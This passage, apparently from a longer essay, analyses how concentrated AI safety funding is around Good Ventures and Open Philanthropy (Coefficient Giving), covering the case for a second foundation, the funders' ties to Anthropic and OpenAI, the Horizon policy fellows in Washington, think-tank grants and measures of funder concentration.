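Filling gaps can therefore justify a modest multiple. Under the more favourable logarithmic assumptions, the first $10 million a year would be worth about 2.4 times as much, but the gaps Todd described are too small to absorb a billion dollars.

To be worth several times as much, the new foundation would also have to be right in many cases where Open Philanthropy was wrong. It would need to find good staff without simply hiring them away from Open Philanthropy, and it would have to last, since a foundation that collapsed like FTX would leave its grantees without the funding they expected. It might also help grantees that want no more than half their money from one source, because each dollar it gave could let them accept another from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere, so the gain is only how much more good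 the dollar does with the grantee than it would have done there.

Coefficient Giving's estimate gives Todd some support. It says that when outside donors ask for advice on AI safety, it can usually recommend grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Donors have reason to discount this a little because it comes from an appeal for their money. It is also an estimate by the main funder's adviser of how much good that funder's restrictions leave undone. But it covers only selected grants, and the value of the best few opportunities doesn't show how much good a billion dollars would do on average.

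Moskovitz had once proposed something similar, to endow an independent grantmaker, but his staff persuaded him that critics would still blame him for its choices. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. People in the city held it against him, although he hadn't voted for Boudin. This is a good reason for him not to create the second foundation himself, but it doesn't affect the case for someone else doing so.

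### Ties to AI companies

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described several connections between Open Philanthropy and the companies whose products it worried about. Besides the 2017 grant to OpenAI, they included these:

- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members.
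- Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, who was now Anthropic's president, and his former housemate Dario Amodei was its chief executive.
- Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member.

Moskovitz replied that he had invested in Anthropic to promote safety and any returns would go to his philanthropy. A spokesman, Mike Levine, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

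These answers deal fairly well with the suspicion that Moskovitz wanted to get richer. But if the returns go to charity, his philanthropy has more to spend when Anthropic does well, and its staff have friends and relatives at the company. The staff may sincerely find it harder to believe that Anthropic is making the world more dangerous.

A funder's conflict of interest matters more when that funder supplies most of the money. With ten funders of equal size, a group that wanted to campaign against Anthropic could avoid the one with a stake in the company. If that funder supplied most of the money, avoiding it would mean giving up most of the group's potential funding, and the group might decide to work on something else without anyone asking it to.

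There is little direct evidence that this has happened. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* repeated the campaigner Holly Elmore's charge that many effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence with AI companies. A funder might instead refuse because it thought such campaigns would fail.

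### The policy fellows in Washington

Politico wrote mainly about the fellowship at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the institute's first fellows, and by late 2023 it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

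Lazzaro (2023) called this covert influence in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, while noting that a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times the fellowship's first budget. But lobbyists have to request meetings with the offices where fellows already work.

Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also feared that licensing would protect the companies already ahead. Levine answered that the rules would burden those companies most and spare smaller rivals building less dangerous systems. Both could be right, since a licence can cost a large company money and still keep competitors out. Among the companies, Altman had urged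 Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't choose fellows for their views on long-term risk and didn't direct them to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in selecting or placing fellows. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

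Zwetsloot's best argument was that Congress has too few technical experts of its own, and without them it depends on company lobbyists. This justifies having fellows, but it doesn't answer Stretton. Offices could publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows off bills their funder is trying to influence, though that restriction would prevent much of the work that makes an AI fellow useful.

The think tanks raise the same problem on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In 2021 it had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $42 million on top of the original $55 million. It also supported the Center for a New American Security. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Moskovitz also helped fund several newer groups, some of which wanted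 limits on advanced AI. RAND and Georgetown's centre said that donors had no control over their conclusions. Even if that is true, a funder can choose which researchers to support. A senator who hears the same warning from three institutes may not realise that they share a donor.

But "took over Washington" was an exaggeration. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that the Senate's AI forums had led to no meaningful legislation that year, and that a well-organised lobby against AI safety rules had appeared. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had gone too far and provoked some of the opposition. If they had, a shared funder would have made the mistake more damaging, because groups that might have tried different approaches were drawing on the same money and advice.

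### Many donors, few advisers

People had hoped for more funders before, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that five new grantmaking bodies had started since the beginning of 2023. Yet at the end of 2024, Todd still found that more than half of AI safety money came from Good Ventures. New funders do little to reduce this reliance on one source if they are small.

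To count funders in a way that allows for their size, economists square each funder's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. The digest's figures give about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. This is real progress if the forecasts are right, but it depends heavily on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. The public's recent interest in AI hasn't yet brought in many new large donors.

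Coefficient Giving's move to working with many donors eases some of the problems of relying on one. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 people on large gifts to AI safety, and its partnerships team grew from two to ten that year, according to Berger. These donors can fund work that Good Ventures won't. The donor's identity also matters in policy, where a conservative think tank is more credible with conservative money and a European one with European money. Having more donors would also make grantees safer if Moskovitz changed his mind again.

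If the same staff find, judge and recommend projects for every donor, a project they misjudge gets no second assessment, however many donors there are. The 72% share for 2025 may understate the staff's influence, because it comes from public grants, which mostly leave out what other donors give on their advice. Moskovitz hoped that more donors would give Open Philanthropy "genuine governance independence" from him. Habryka doubted that its staff would stop considering Moskovitz's interests, and thought a donor with more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation, perhaps with some of the same people.

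Habryka's proposal would do more for independence, although former colleagues would keep many of their old opinions. It would also make harmful projects harder to hold back. One participant in the 2024 discussion recalled that FTX, which gave out money quickly, had funded things that embarrassed the whole movement.

Coefficient Giving seems to recognise the problem, since it welcomes Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as independent advisers. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been funding technical safety research when Coefficient Giving's own spending was too slow. A new donor could add to that independence by hiring a few staff and asking Coefficient Giving which AI projects it had turned down.
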